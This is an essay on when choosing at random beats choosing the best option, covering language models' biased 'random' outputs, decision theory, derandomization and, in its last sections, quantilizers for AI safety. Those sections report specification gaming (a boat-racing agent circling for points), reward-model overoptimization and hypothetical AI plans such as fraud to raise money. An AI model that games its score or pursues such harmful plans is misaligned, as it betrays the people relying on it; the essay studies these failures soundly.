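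One of the 15 was a coin with a 70% chance of landing on a particular side. When each toss was a separate request, six models missed that figure by 31 or 32 percentage points, about the same error as if they had given the more likely side every time. A model that gives many tosses in a single reply can see its earlier answers and correct for them, but a real coin produces the right proportions without any such correction.

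The 11 models, which included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may have different failure rates. Models also don't fail at every task. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, most models' choices were close to uniform when they had to invent a four-digit PIN. But with 10,000 possible PINs, only a very large sample would reveal a mild preference for some of them.

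The bias also affects what models write. Zhao and colleagues asked six models to write 1,000 medical exam questions each and to place the correct answer at random among A, B, C and D. GPT-OSS-120B put it under C 54.6% of the time and under A only 4.5% of the time, so a student who knew no medicine could have answered more than half the questions correctly by always choosing C.

The same six models also wrote 1,000 image-generator prompts each, describing a person in a coat. The coat was supposed to have one of seven colors with equal probability, but Llama 3.3 made it green in 96% of its descriptions. Heights were supposed to have a standard deviation of 10 cm, but none of the models reached 6 cm. GPT-4o described no Hispanic people, although the instructions called for 20%. Drawing words at random does not guarantee varied ideas, because two descriptions can differ in nearly every word and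 still describe the same person in the same coat.

A model that can run code can easily avoid this problem. Zhao and colleagues say that people who need sound statistics usually have the model write a short program that calls a random number generator. The model then gets its randomness from an outside source, as a person does by flipping a coin.

### Agents left without a goal

In these tests, someone told the model what to randomize. *Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments* (Ou, 2026) describes an informal trial in which Ou gave an AI agent an empty computer and told it only to decide for itself what to do. For 42 rounds, the agent set itself a goal, carried it out, and then looked for a new goal in what it had left behind.

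In Ou's trial, Anthropic's Claude always built Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die according to simple rules, and OpenAI's Codex always built a to-do list app. Ou had expected random results, but he got the same two projects even after restarting the trial several times on a fresh machine. Some details changed. For example, Claude usually wrote in Python but occasionally in C or Go.

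In another run, Ou told Claude to spend about 20% of its effort exploring new possibilities. Claude still worked on simulated life, but it went deeper into the mathematics instead of adding one shallow feature after another, as it had without that instruction.

This is one person's report about two models, so we can't infer from it how common such behavior is. It also doesn't show that the agents tried to act at random and failed, because nobody had asked them to. A person with a favorite hobby might also spend every free day the same way. But the trial is a reason not to assume that an agent without a goal will act randomly. Ou suggests that, with nothing else to guide it, each model did whatever its training had made most likely.

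### Where the chance comes in

Konovalova and Pachur attribute variation in choices to noise in perception and thought, uncertainty about the environment, and errors in carrying out a choice, for instance under time pressure. It is hard to say which of these produces sequences resembling coin flips in people and pigeons. Icard reports that many neurons in the cortex signal a quantity, such as the orientation of a line, by their average firing rate, while the exact timing looks random. It is still an open question how much this apparent randomness affects behavior, and whether an animal can use it when it needs to be unpredictable.

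Pigeons and trained students chose almost at random between two keys that the experimenter had provided, but their movements were not random, since they reliably hit a key. When people had to recall letters or heights, each choice depended on the one before. None of these experiments tested whether people can choose a goal at random.

Programmers build chance into language models at a known point, the selection of the next token. In Ou's trial, that was apparently enough to change the programming language between runs, but not the project.

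## Why leave a choice to chance if the options can be compared?

An agent can use a coin or a random number generator to avoid the biases that people and language models show when they try to randomize. But if it can compare its options, it could take the best one instead. A short proof shows that, under fairly ordinary assumptions, taking the best option never does worse than choosing at random.

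### The averaging argument

Suppose an agent lets chance choose from its option set, A, and takes each option a with probability δ(a). To get the expected utility of this mixture, we average over the states of the world and over the options:

EU(δ) = Σₛ p(s) Σₐ δ(a) × U(a, s) = Σₐ δ(a) × EU(a)

The second step only changes the order in which we add the terms. The result is a weighted average of the options' expected utilities. An average can't be higher than the highest number in it, so no mixture has a higher expected utility than the best option.

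For the driver at the stop sign, stopping was worth −1.1 and driving through −2. If he drives through with probability r, his expected utility is −1.1 − 0.9r, so he does best by always stopping (r = 0). If the chance of a hidden patrol officer were 0.055 instead of 0.1, driving through would also be worth −1.1, and so would any random mix of the two, so tossing a coin would neither help nor hurt.

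Icard points out that the proof assumes the state of the world does not depend on the agent's choice, and that an option is worth the same whether the agent picks it deliberately or by chance. Exceptions can arise when the agent faces opponents who can predict it, has limited memory, or distrusts its own estimates.

The argument applies to policies as well as single acts. A visitor to a city who plans to toss a coin at each of ten corners to choose left or right could make all ten tosses beforehand and write down the results. There are 1,024 possible lists, and each describes a fixed route. The expected value of her random walk is the average value of those routes, so some route must be at least as good as the random walk. To find such a route, she would have to use what she knows about the city.

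The physicist E. T. Jaynes, as quoted by Icard, held that whenever there is a randomized way of doing something, there is also a nonrandomized way that gets better results from the same data but requires more thinking. This claim is stronger than the averaging argument, which shows only that some fixed method does at least as well.

### Fixed methods that are worse than random

Adding randomness often does improve a computer program, which seems to count against Jaynes. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Worse Than Random*, explains such cases with the example of a combination lock. The lock opens when someone enters the right four numbers in order, each chosen from 20, so there are 20⁴ = 160,000 combinations. Someone who knows nothing about the right one could try three methods:

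- She could enter 0-0-0-0 again and again. She has a 1 in 160,000 chance of opening the lock on the first try, and if that fails, she will never open it.
- She could enter a random combination each time. This takes 160,000 tries on average, and after that many tries there is still a 37% chance that the lock is closed.
- She could work through the combinations in order. This takes about 80,000 tries on average and never more than 160,000.

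On the first try, 0-0-0-0 is as good a guess as any. When it fails, she can rule it out, and each remaining combination has a 1 in 159,999 chance of being right. The first two methods ignore this information, though the second method's random guesses are unlikely to repeat earlier ones. Only the third method makes full use of it.

If a lock's combination changed at random every second, entering 0-0-0-0 every time would work as well as guessing at random. Random guessing is better than repeating 0-0-0-0 only because the combination stays the same, and anyone who knows that can do better by never repeating a guess.

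A systematic method can also be worse than random guessing. Yudkowsky mentions that a combination dial often opens if each number is within two of the right one. Suppose a dial has 50 numbers and the combination has three steps. Trying the combinations in order would take more than 50,000 tries on average, because most guesses barely differ from the one before. Random guessing would take about 1,000. But someone who knows about the tolerance can try only every fifth number, which leaves 1,000 combinations and takes about 500 tries.

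Yudkowsky concludes that adding noise improves a method only if some step of it was doing worse than random. A person standing in a pit of lava would do better to run in a random direction than to stay put, because staying put is so bad. He argues that if we know enough to see that a fixed method is unusually bad, we can usually use the same knowledge to find a fixed method that is better than the random one.

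He applies this to noise in learning, too. Imagine a simple neural network that estimates how often a blue card comes up. The true figure is 70%, but the network predicts 90% because it adjusts too strongly to each card it sees. Its programmer could correct this by shuffling in extra cards that are blue or red with equal probability, until the prediction falls to 70%. But if the original cards came in a regular order, seven blue and then three red, the extra cards might hide the pattern. Making the network adjust less to each card would be better.

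Many search programs use chance more sensibly. A hill-climbing program starts with one possible solution, looks at similar ones, called neighbors, and moves to a better one. It can get stuck at a solution that is better than all its neighbors but still poor, so programmers often have it start again from a random point. Some versions also choose the next step by chance, such as by giving the best neighbor an 80% probability and three others 10%, 9% and 1%. Yudkowsky observes that when such a program performs badly, programmers change those percentages rather than look for a more random source of numbers. The knowledge built into the program is in the set of neighbors and their probabilities.

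### The cost of thinking

Yudkowsky allows for cases in which the effort of using all one's knowledge outweighs the benefit. Suppose the visitor would need five minutes to work out which of two buses is faster, and the faster bus would save her only two. She should just get on a bus. That alone doesn't give her a reason to toss a coin, because she could equally well take the bus parked nearer to her.

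Randomizing is useful when an arbitrary fixed habit might fit the problem badly. Quicksort, a common method for sorting a list, is an example. It picks one item, compares every other item with it, puts the smaller ones on one side and the larger ones on the other, and then does the same with each side. If it always picks the first item and a list of 1,000 items is already in order, each round removes only one item, and sorting takes 499,500 comparisons. If it picks items at random, sorting takes about 11,000 comparisons on average, whatever order the list was in.

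If every order of the list were equally likely, always picking the first item would also take about 11,000 comparisons on average, as we would expect from the averaging argument. Random picking is better only because real lists are often already sorted. A programmer who realizes this can have the program pick the middle item, which works very well on sorted lists but will be slow on some other order.

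*The Power of Noise* (2014), an essay replying to Yudkowsky, accepts the averaging argument but defends randomizing in software for this kind of reason. Programmers build large programs out of parts they want to reuse. If a part works well only when its inputs follow a certain probability distribution, every program that uses it has to supply inputs that follow that distribution, and nobody can tell from a single input whether it does. A part that works on any input avoids the problem. A programmer who knew all the future uses might be able to write something better without randomness, but the author of a sorting routine can't know them.

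Icard proposes that an agent with no further opportunity to think should randomize if the best option it has found involves randomizing. It can do this even if it expects that more thought would have led it to a fixed choice.

### The weighted majority dispute

Some proofs also seem to favor randomized methods outright. Yudkowsky discusses one in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (2008). A program answers a series of yes-or-no questions with the help of n experts, some of whom may be bad. Each expert starts with a weight of 1. For each question, the program gives the answer with more total weight behind it, then learns the right answer and halves the weight of every expert who was wrong.

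When the program makes a mistake, at least half the total weight was on the wrong side, so the total falls by at least a quarter. After M mistakes, it is at most n × (3/4)ᴹ. If the best expert has made m mistakes, that expert alone still has a weight of (1/2)ᵐ, which can't be more than the total. It follows that

M ≤ 2.41 × (m + log₂ n)

Now let the program answer at random, saying yes with a probability equal to the share of the weight behind yes. If a fraction F of the weight is on the wrong side, the program has a probability F of making a mistake, and the total weight falls by the fraction F/2. The same comparison with the best expert's weight then gives a limit on the expected number of mistakes:

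M ≤ 1.39 × m + 2 ln n

With 16 experts, the best of whom makes 20 mistakes, the first formula gives a maximum of 57 mistakes and the second gives a maximum average of about 33. The program seems to improve by sometimes giving the answer it rates as less likely.

Avrim Blum, the computer scientist whose 1996 version of the proofs Yudkowsky uses, explained that randomizing "dilutes the worst case". The worst case for the fixed program is a series of questions on which the experts who are wrong always hold slightly more than half the weight. The program then gets every question wrong, and the bad experts lose influence as slowly as possible. The randomized program would get about half of those questions right.

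Yudkowsky replies that questions would fall into this pattern only if an adversary who could predict the program had arranged them. The second proof assumes that the adversary cannot predict the random draws. If we gave the adversary a copy of the random numbers, the better guarantee would disappear, even though the program would make the same guesses. He adds that a lower maximum number of mistakes doesn't mean fewer mistakes. A program proven to make at most 100 mistakes may still make more mistakes than a program proven to make at most 1,000.

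When nobody is choosing the questions to make the program fail, the fixed program should usually be right more often than the randomized one. Suppose 70% of the weight favors yes, and yes is right 70% of the time. The fixed program always answers yes, so it is right 70% of the time. The randomized program answers yes with probability 0.7, so it is right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%.

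The proof compares worst cases, while the averaging argument compares expected results, so the proof doesn't refute it. Yudkowsky is right that the proof gives a weather forecaster no reason to randomize. But an adversary doesn't have to be as powerful as he suggests for randomizing to help. *The Power of Noise* points out that a person who keeps losing at rock-paper-scissors to a somewhat better opponent can stop losing on average by playing at random.

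### Removing randomness from algorithms

Computer scientists have been testing something close to Jaynes's principle for decades. In derandomization research, they try to replace randomized algorithms with ones that use no random numbers but need about as much time or memory. One central question, known as P versus BPP, is whether every problem that a randomized algorithm can solve in a reasonable time, with a small chance of error, also has a reasonably fast algorithm that uses no randomness and is never wrong. "Reasonable" here means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) describes the question as unsolved. But in 1997 Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson proved that the answer is yes if certain problems are as hard as they seem to be, and most computer scientists now expect that answer.

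The usual way to remove chance from a randomized algorithm is to replace its random numbers with pseudorandom ones that barely change how likely it is to give each answer. If the seeds are short enough, a computer can run the algorithm once with every seed, which takes about a million runs for 20-bit seeds, and take the majority answer. *The Power of Noise* notes that this is not what Yudkowsky had in mind when he recommended reasoning carefully about the likely inputs.

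In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof, found by one of its models, that randomness adds nothing for algorithms whose memory grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, calls the result a "full derandomization". Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI soon added a version in Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), the proof replaces earlier techniques that relied on pseudorandom numbers. It works in stages toward the probability that the randomized algorithm would output yes. This is closer to what Jaynes described, since the computer works out the probability without sampling.

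Researchers found nonrandom algorithms for two other problems in 2026. In June, five researchers found a very fast way to match people in two groups with acceptable partners, using many processors at once. Aaronson (2026), in *Bipartite matching is in NC!*, calls this a central problem in derandomization, open since the 1980s. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published an algorithm that finds the shortest network connecting a set of points, in time proportional to the size of the input. Until then, only a randomized algorithm was known to be that fast, as Aaronson reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The main ideas for the new algorithm came from an AI model.

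These results support Jaynes's principle, at least as a guide to what is possible. They also show how much extra thinking it can take to find a method that doesn't use randomness. For decades, anyone who needed one of these fast algorithms was right to use the randomized version.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organization, is attempting something similar with neural networks. It published an account of its progress, *Competing with sampling*, in November 2025. According to a summary by 4o4-ai, the goal is to estimate properties of a network's outputs, such as the probability of a catastrophic one, more efficiently than by random sampling. Sampling often misses rare events. If a network produces a disastrous output for one input in a billion, a test on a million random inputs has only a 0.1% chance of including such an input. ARC wants to estimate the probability from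 the network's internal structure instead.

It has since reported fairly general methods competitive with sampling on one family of mathematical problems, and has launched a public contest to improve its estimates for simple networks with random weights. Those networks are still very different from the large models people use, so random sampling remains the obvious method for now.

### Ties

Even if all this thinking took no time or effort, it would not settle a choice between equally good options. The traditional example is Buridan's ass, a hungry donkey that stands between two identical piles of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished between choosing an option because one prefers it and picking one without a preference, as when a shopper takes one of many identical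 cans of soup from a shelf.

Leibniz thought true ties never happen, because there is always some difference between the options. Whether or not he was right, a difference can be too small to be worth finding. A coin toss would save the donkey, but a fixed habit would also work, as it would for the visitor choosing between two cafés.

*Random Decisions as Rational Decisions* (Shao, 2025) discusses the philosopher Eugene Chislenko's objection that tossing a coin to break a tie creates more ties, because one must first choose which coin to use and which option gets heads. If one can settle those ties without a coin, one could have settled the original tie in the same way.

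Shao answers that tossing a coin can itself reduce regret. People feel less responsible for a result they put down to luck. Suppose you must choose between two lottery tickets, one of which wins. If you choose the losing ticket yourself, you know you would have won with the other one. If you toss a coin and lose, your alternative was to choose a ticket yourself, and you might still have lost.

Shao's example is a choice between two restaurants. A meal at one has a utility of 10 and a meal at the other has a utility of 5, but you have forgotten which is which. Either choice has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, minus some amount for the regret you might feel. If you would feel less regret after tossing a coin, tossing one has the higher expected utility.

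This could be true even when the options are not quite equal. If you are 51% sure that restaurant A is better, choosing A is worth 7.55 before accounting for regret, choosing B is worth 7.45, and tossing a fair coin is worth 7.5. The coin is the best choice if it reduces your expected regret by more than 0.05 compared with choosing A.

Shao's conclusion is compatible with the averaging argument because it drops the argument's assumption that an option is worth the same however you came to take it. A bad meal after a coin toss is a different outcome from a bad meal you chose. But the amounts of regret in the example are assumptions, and some people might regret having left the decision to a coin. Other people may also object. Shao mentions a New York judge who promptly drew criticism for tossing a coin to decide between a 20-day and a 30-day jail sentence.

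### Tossing a coin over a major decision

In *Heads or Tails* (2020), the economist Steven Levitt describes a website where people struggling with a decision could toss a virtual coin. One side meant making a change, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship, and the other meant leaving things as they were. Visitors tossed the coin more than 20,000 times, and Levitt sent them surveys two months and six months later.

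The participants didn't have to obey the coin, and many didn't. But for important decisions, people whose coin came up for change were more likely to make the change. Six months later, they reported being happier, on average, than people whose coin came up for staying put.

The random draw makes this more informative than comparing people who quit their jobs with people who didn't, since those groups might have differed from the start. Reduced regret can't easily explain the result either, because both groups in the study had tossed a coin.

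If the participants' options had been equally good, it should not have mattered which way the coin landed. The result suggests that many of them were too reluctant to make a change, which made their usual way of deciding worse than random, like entering 0-0-0-0 again and again. If so, by Yudkowsky's reasoning, a person who is torn over an important change and resembles Levitt's participants should expect to do better by making the change than by tossing a coin.

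The participants were volunteers who could not make up their minds and were willing to consult a coin, so the result may not apply to people who clearly prefer to stay. They reported their own happiness, and six months is a short time to judge the end of a marriage or a career. Many never answered the later surveys. If people who were unhappy with a change they had made were especially unlikely to reply, the benefit would look larger than it was.

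## When does a randomized strategy beat every fixed one?

The averaging argument shows that no random mixture of options has a higher expected utility than the best option in it. The argument assumes that the state of the world does not depend on how the agent chooses, which is false when somebody can predict the agent. It also assumes that the agent can carry out the fixed policies that the random policy mixes, which may be false when the agent has too little memory. Finally, it assumes that the agent's estimates of expected utility are correct.

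### When somebody can predict the agent

Ann and Bob play matching pennies for one coin a game, and Ann wins if their choices match. Whatever they choose, the loser would have done better by choosing the other side, so no pair of fixed choices is stable.

Suppose Ann plays heads with probability h. If Bob plays heads, she wins with probability h and loses with probability 1 − h, so her average winnings are 2h − 1. If he plays tails, they are 1 − 2h. If Bob can work out h, he will choose whichever is worse for her, which leaves her with

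V(h) = −|2h − 1|

If Ann always plays heads, or always plays tails, she loses a coin in every game. If she tosses a fair coin, she breaks even on average whatever Bob does. With any mix in between, she loses coins on average. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, considers the case where she plays heads 75% of the time. Bob responds by always playing tails, so Ann loses 75% of the games, or half a coin per game on average.

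The averaging argument fails here because it uses the same probabilities for the states of the world whichever option the agent takes. The relevant state is Bob's move, which depends on Ann's policy. Always playing heads and always playing tails are each worth −1 to Ann, so their average is −1, but tossing a fair coin is worth 0.

If both players toss fair coins, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, after John Nash, who proved that under weak conditions every game has at least one if the players may randomize.

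Icard describes a penalty kick in soccer as a game of this kind. The kicker has gone right three times in a row, so the goalkeeper expects right again. But the kicker may foresee this and go left, and the goalkeeper may foresee that, and so on. A kicker who picks a side at random doesn't need to predict what the goalkeeper expects, because the goalkeeper will guess wrong half the time. Icard notes that professional kickers and goalkeepers appear to randomize.

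Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey argued in 1982 that game theory gives no special reason to randomize. On their view, Ann should treat Bob's move like any other unknown, estimate its probability from everything she knows about him, and choose the best response. If she thinks he plays heads 60% of the time, she can expect to win an average of 0.2 coins per game by always playing heads, and an average of zero by tossing a coin. If she thinks he plays heads exactly half the time, every strategy is equally good, including tossing a coin.

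They are right if Bob's move doesn't depend on Ann's policy. But if Ann starts playing heads every time, Bob may notice and switch to tails. According to *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (2011), a player who can predict the opponent's next move with probability 1/2 + δ wins 2δ coins per game on average. If Bob can guess Ann's moves 55% of the time, she will lose about 10 coins in 100 games. Ann should therefore try to model Bob if she can predict him better than he can predict her, and randomize if she can't.

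In an example from Zollman, the professional poker player Annie Duke faced Erik Seidel, who knew her play well. Whenever she adapted to him, he adapted faster. She then switched to a strategy that limited how much she could lose to a better player, and she beat him. One win is weak evidence that the strategy works, but her reasoning was sound.

Even a player who needs to be unpredictable may not need to randomize. Zollman describes a simplified poker game based on one that Richard Bellman and David Blackwell analyzed in 1949. The two players, a bettor and a responder, each put $1 in the pot. The responder has a card showing a number y between 0 and 1, which both players can see. The bettor has a hidden card that is equally likely to show any number between 0 and 1. The bettor may then bet $2, and if he does, the responder either gives up the pot or matches the bet. The higher card wins.

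The bettor should always bet if he has the higher card. If he has the lower one, he should bluff with probability (1 − y)/2y, if y is at least 1/3. When y is 0.5, he bluffs half the time that he has the lower card, so he has the higher card in two-thirds of his bets. A responder who matches them loses $2 twice for every time she wins $4, so she does no better than by giving up.

The bettor could instead bluff whenever his card is below 0.25, and never when it is between 0.25 and 0.5. This is a fixed rule, but the responder can't see his card, so his bluffs are just as unpredictable to her. Randomizing beats every fixed strategy only if the agent has no private information of this kind to base its choices on.

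### Death in Damascus

In the Death in Damascus problem, which the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced in 1978, the opponent is a nearly perfect predictor. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) describes a version in which Tereza meets Death in Damascus and can either stay or flee to Aleppo. Death works from an appointment book that specifies a time and a place. Because Death reliably predicts where she will be, deciding to flee gives her evidence that the appointment is in Aleppo, which is a reason to stay. Deciding to stay likewise gives her a reason to flee.

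If the prediction is perfect, she dies in either city. Now suppose she has a coin, and Death can foresee that she will toss it but not how it will land. If she goes to Damascus with probability d, Death should wait in the more likely city, and her chance of survival is the smaller of d and 1 − d. This is highest when d is 1/2, so a fair coin raises her chance of survival from 0 to 50%. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) allows for Death tossing a coin too, but that can't reduce her chance of survival.

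Zollman points out that Tereza benefits from Death's uncertainty, not her own. If she could decide on Aleppo without Death predicting it, she would not need a coin. If Death could still read her mind after she saw how the coin landed, tossing it would not save her. A predictor might also penalize an agent for randomizing. According to *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), Robert Nozick stipulated such a penalty for Newcomb's problem, another puzzle about a predictor.

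Philosophers disagree about whether theories of rational choice recommend tossing the coin. Evidential decision theory judges an act by what the agent should expect on learning that she has done it, so it recommends tossing. Causal decision theory judges an act by what it would bring about, and Tereza's choice can't change what Death has already written in the book. In 2014 the philosopher Arif Ahmed argued that causal decision theory therefore gives the wrong advice if the coin costs a small fee. As *Dicing with death* explains, someone who is completely undecided thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city. She therefore expects a 50% chance of surviving whether she stays or leaves, so she sees no reason to pay for a coin.

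*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) describes the same difficulty with a man called Carl, who follows causal decision theory. Suppose that surviving is worth 1,000 to him and traveling to Aleppo costs 1. His beliefs settle when he gives a probability of 50.05% to Death being in Damascus, because both cities then seem equally good:

Damascus: 0.4995 × 1,000 = 499.5

Aleppo: 0.5005 × 1,000 − 1 = 499.5

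Tossing a coin between them also seems to be worth 499.5, so Carl will not pay 1 for it. But he is certain that, without the coin, Death will find him wherever he goes.

Some causal decision theorists reply that this is a case where any choice will look wrong afterward. *Cheating Death in Damascus* treats Ahmed's case as a counterexample to causal decision theory. The criticism seems justified, because half the people who pay for the coin survive and everyone who refuses it dies.

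### When memory is limited

Suppose a visitor tosses a coin at each of ten street corners to decide which way to go. She could instead follow a list of turns made in advance, but she would have to keep the list and know which corner she had reached. If she can't do both, she may be unable to follow any of the fixed routes, though she can still toss a coin at each corner.

The absent-minded driver problem, which the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published in 1997, shows how much randomizing can matter. To get home, a driver has to turn at the second of two identical intersections. Getting home is worth 4, turning at the first intersection is worth 0, and missing both turns is worth 1. When he comes to an intersection, he can't remember whether he has already passed one.

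Any fixed policy must treat the two intersections alike. If he always turns, he gets 0, and if he always continues, he gets 1. Tossing a single coin before he sets off, to choose between these policies, is worth 0.5. But suppose he makes a new random choice at each intersection and continues with probability p. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and misses both turns with probability p², so his expected utility is

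4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3. He could roll a die at each intersection and turn only on a five or a six. He would get home only two times in nine, but no fixed policy, or mixture of fixed policies chosen in advance, would ever get him there.

Zollman raises the objection that the driver will want to abandon this plan on the road. He always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so when he is at an intersection, there is a 2/5 chance that it is the second. Turning immediately is therefore worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6, which is more than the 4/3 his plan was worth when he set off. But the plan is now worth more too, because he may already have passed the first intersection safely. Following it is worth 4/3 if he is at the first intersection and 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2 if he is at the second. The average is 3/5 × 4/3 + 2/5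 × 2, which is also 1.6. He gains nothing by departing from the plan once, and if he turned every time he reasoned this way, he would never get past the first intersection.

Randomness can also help an agent learn. Icard presents a result that Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover published in the early 1970s. A machine watches a coin being flipped and has to guess which of two types it is. One type lands heads 99% of the time and the other 90%, and both are equally likely at the start. The machine has only two states, one for each guess, so it can remember only its current guess.

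The best fixed machine guesses the 99% coin until the first tails, then guesses the 90% coin from then on. After 100 flips, it is right about 68% of the time. But even a 99% coin eventually lands tails, so the machine's accuracy falls to 57% after 200 flips and is close to chance by 500. A machine that went back to its first guess after every heads would do little better, at 54.5%, because its guess would depend only on the last flip.

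The best randomized machine also changes its guess after tails, but each later heads gives it about a 3% chance of changing back. With the 99% coin, the machine leaves the correct guess on 1% of flips and returns to it on about 3.3%, so it spends about 3.3/(3.3 + 1), or 77%, of its time on the correct guess. With the 90% coin, it moves to the correct guess on 10% of flips and leaves it on about 3%, which again gives 77%. It reaches this accuracy after a few dozen flips and stays there.

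The randomized machine does not need a counter, but a machine with more memory could do the same job without chance by counting consecutive heads and changing back after a suitable number. With enough memory to count all the heads and tails, it would almost always be right after 500 flips, since one type of coin would give about five tails on average and the other about 50.

This doesn't contradict the 2026 proof that randomness adds nothing for algorithms whose memory grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Those algorithms can reread the input and use more memory when it is longer, while the two-state machine reads each flip once and has only two states however many flips there are.

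Icard also extends his stop-sign example to a driver who will meet 35 signs. Driving through each one still has an expected cost of 2. Wear on the car builds up, so that stopping K times costs 1.1ᴷ in total. The expected cost of the whole trip is

1.1ᴷ + 2 × (35 − K)

The 32nd stop adds about 1.9 to the wear, which is less than the cost of driving through, and the 33rd would add about 2.1, which is more. The driver should therefore stop 32 times and drive through three signs, in any order, but to do this he has to keep count. If he can't, he can drive through each sign with probability 0.1.

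| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Stop at exactly 32 signs (needs memory) | 27.1 |
| Drive through each sign with probability 0.1 | 27.4 |
| Always stop | 28.1 |
| Always drive through | 71 |

Randomizing gives the driver most of the benefit of counting, though that benefit is small. He needs to randomize only if the signs all look the same to him. If he could recognize the three signs nearest his home, he could drive through those and stop at the rest, without keeping count or randomizing. The pigeons that pecked at random instead of learning a long pattern likewise had less to remember.

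In a more practical example, a restaurant owner wants to know how many different people ate there during the year but has no room to store thousands of names. Icard describes a method that stores only one number. The owner chooses a random function that turns each name into a number between 0 and 1, and keeps the smallest number seen so far. A returning customer always produces the same number, so repeat visits change nothing. With n different customers, the smallest number is typically around 1/n. If it is 0.0005 at the end of the year, the owner can estimate about 2,000 different customers. This estimate is rough, but no fixed method with so little memory comes close to the right answer for every possible sequence of customers.

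### When the agent's estimates are wrong

Suppose an agent scores 1,000 plans and takes the one with the highest score. If some plans are scored too high, it will probably take one of them. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) mentions a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The program got its highest score by driving in a small circle to hit the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race.

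Language models have a similar problem. A simple way to improve a model's answers is to generate N of them and pick the best using a second model, called a reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains that the reward model may be accurate only for typical answers. As N grows, the winning answers become less typical, and their real quality can fall.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through an example with only five possible outputs, so every figure can be calculated exactly. Choosing among them with the original probabilities gives an average true reward of about 0.31. Shifting the probabilities toward outputs that rate highly on a flawed score first raises that average to about 0.67, but shifting them further lowers it to about 0.40.

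The averaging argument still applies to the scores, since no random draw has a higher average score than the top plan. But if the scores are wrong, the top-scoring plan may not be the best one. An agent that knew how its scores were wrong could correct them and then take the best plan. *From Curiosity to Caution* tries something like this by lowering the scores of answers about which the reward model is uncertain.

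Jessica Taylor proposed the "quantilizer", a method for agents that don't know where their errors are. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where she worked, described it in a 2015 announcement, *New paper*. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the plans a person might come up with, weighted by how likely a person is to choose each one. It ranks the plans by expected utility, keeps those that make up the top fraction q of the probability, and draws one of them at random in proportion to its base probability. With q = 1, it draws from the whole base distribution. As q approaches 0, it approaches an agent that always takes the plan with the highest expected utility that the base distribution allows.

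We can limit the harm a quantilizer does without knowing which plans are harmful. Let c(a) be the hidden cost of plan a, which may be zero but not negative. The quantilizer discards the plans outside the top fraction and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1. This multiplies them by at most 1/q, so its probability Q(a) of choosing any plan satisfies

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

If we multiply both sides by the hidden cost and add up over all plans, we get

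Σₐ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σₐ γ(a) × c(a)

A quantilizer that draws from the top fraction q of the base distribution therefore causes at most 1/q times the expected harm of drawing from the whole distribution. If it draws from the top 10%, the expected harm is at most 10 times as high.

Suppose a charity asks an AI system to raise money, and its base distribution contains 1,000 equally likely plans that an employee might propose. One of them is a fraud that would raise the most money but do 1,000 units of damage. An agent that picks at random from all 1,000 plans causes one unit of damage on average. An agent that takes the top plan always commits the fraud and causes 1,000 units. The 10% quantilizer picks at random from the top 100 plans, so it commits the fraud 1% of the time and causes 10 units of damage on average, which is exactly the limit.

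Always taking the 50th-best plan would have avoided the fraud, but the hidden damage might have been in that plan instead. A fixed rule leads to one plan, and in the worst case the damage is in that one. The quantilizer's limit holds wherever the damage is, even if an opponent who knows the agent's policy chooses where to put it. The problem resembles matching pennies in this respect. If we knew where the damage was, some fixed choice would be at least as good as the quantilizer, by the averaging argument.

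Taylor also showed that quantilizers are the best agents with this guarantee. An agent that chose some plan a with a probability above γ(a)/q would break the limit if all the hidden cost were in that plan, so every plan's probability must be at or below γ(a)/q. A quantilizer gets the highest expected utility within those limits by giving the best plans as much probability as allowed until the probabilities add up to 1.

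Selecting the best of N random answers has a similar guarantee. The selected answer must be one the model wrote, and the chance that any particular answer appears among the N is at most N times its base probability. So the expected hidden cost is at most N times the base cost, and the guarantee weakens as N grows.

### Where the safety comes from

A quantilizer's safety depends on its base distribution. MIRI imagines one that has to reduce cancer rates. It could do so by increasing the rate of some other fatal illness, because people would die before they got cancer. A person working on cancer would almost never propose this, so a base distribution of human plans gives it a tiny probability, and a 10% quantilizer can raise that probability at most tenfold. The same applies to plans in which the agent hands its task to another program that maximizes the score.

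If we replaced the human plans with random strings of 100 characters, each drawn uniformly from the 26 letters and a space, there would be about 10¹⁴³ possible strings, nearly all of them gibberish. The base cost would be very low, because gibberish does little harm, but the top 10% of strings would be almost all gibberish too. To get a usable plan, we would have to make q so small that the limit of 1/q times the base cost would allow almost anything. Conscience, habit and fear of prison usually keep employees from proposing fraud, so fraud is rare in a base distribution drawn from their behavior. A uniform draw gives a fraudulent plan the same probability as an honest one, so harmful plans would no longer be especially rare among those that make sense.

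Staying close to a sensible base distribution isn't always enough either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* includes a second flawed score, which gives a high rating to a bad output that is already fairly likely. One method restricted to limited changes to the base distribution raised the flawed score to 0.87 but reduced the true reward from about 0.31 to 0.04.

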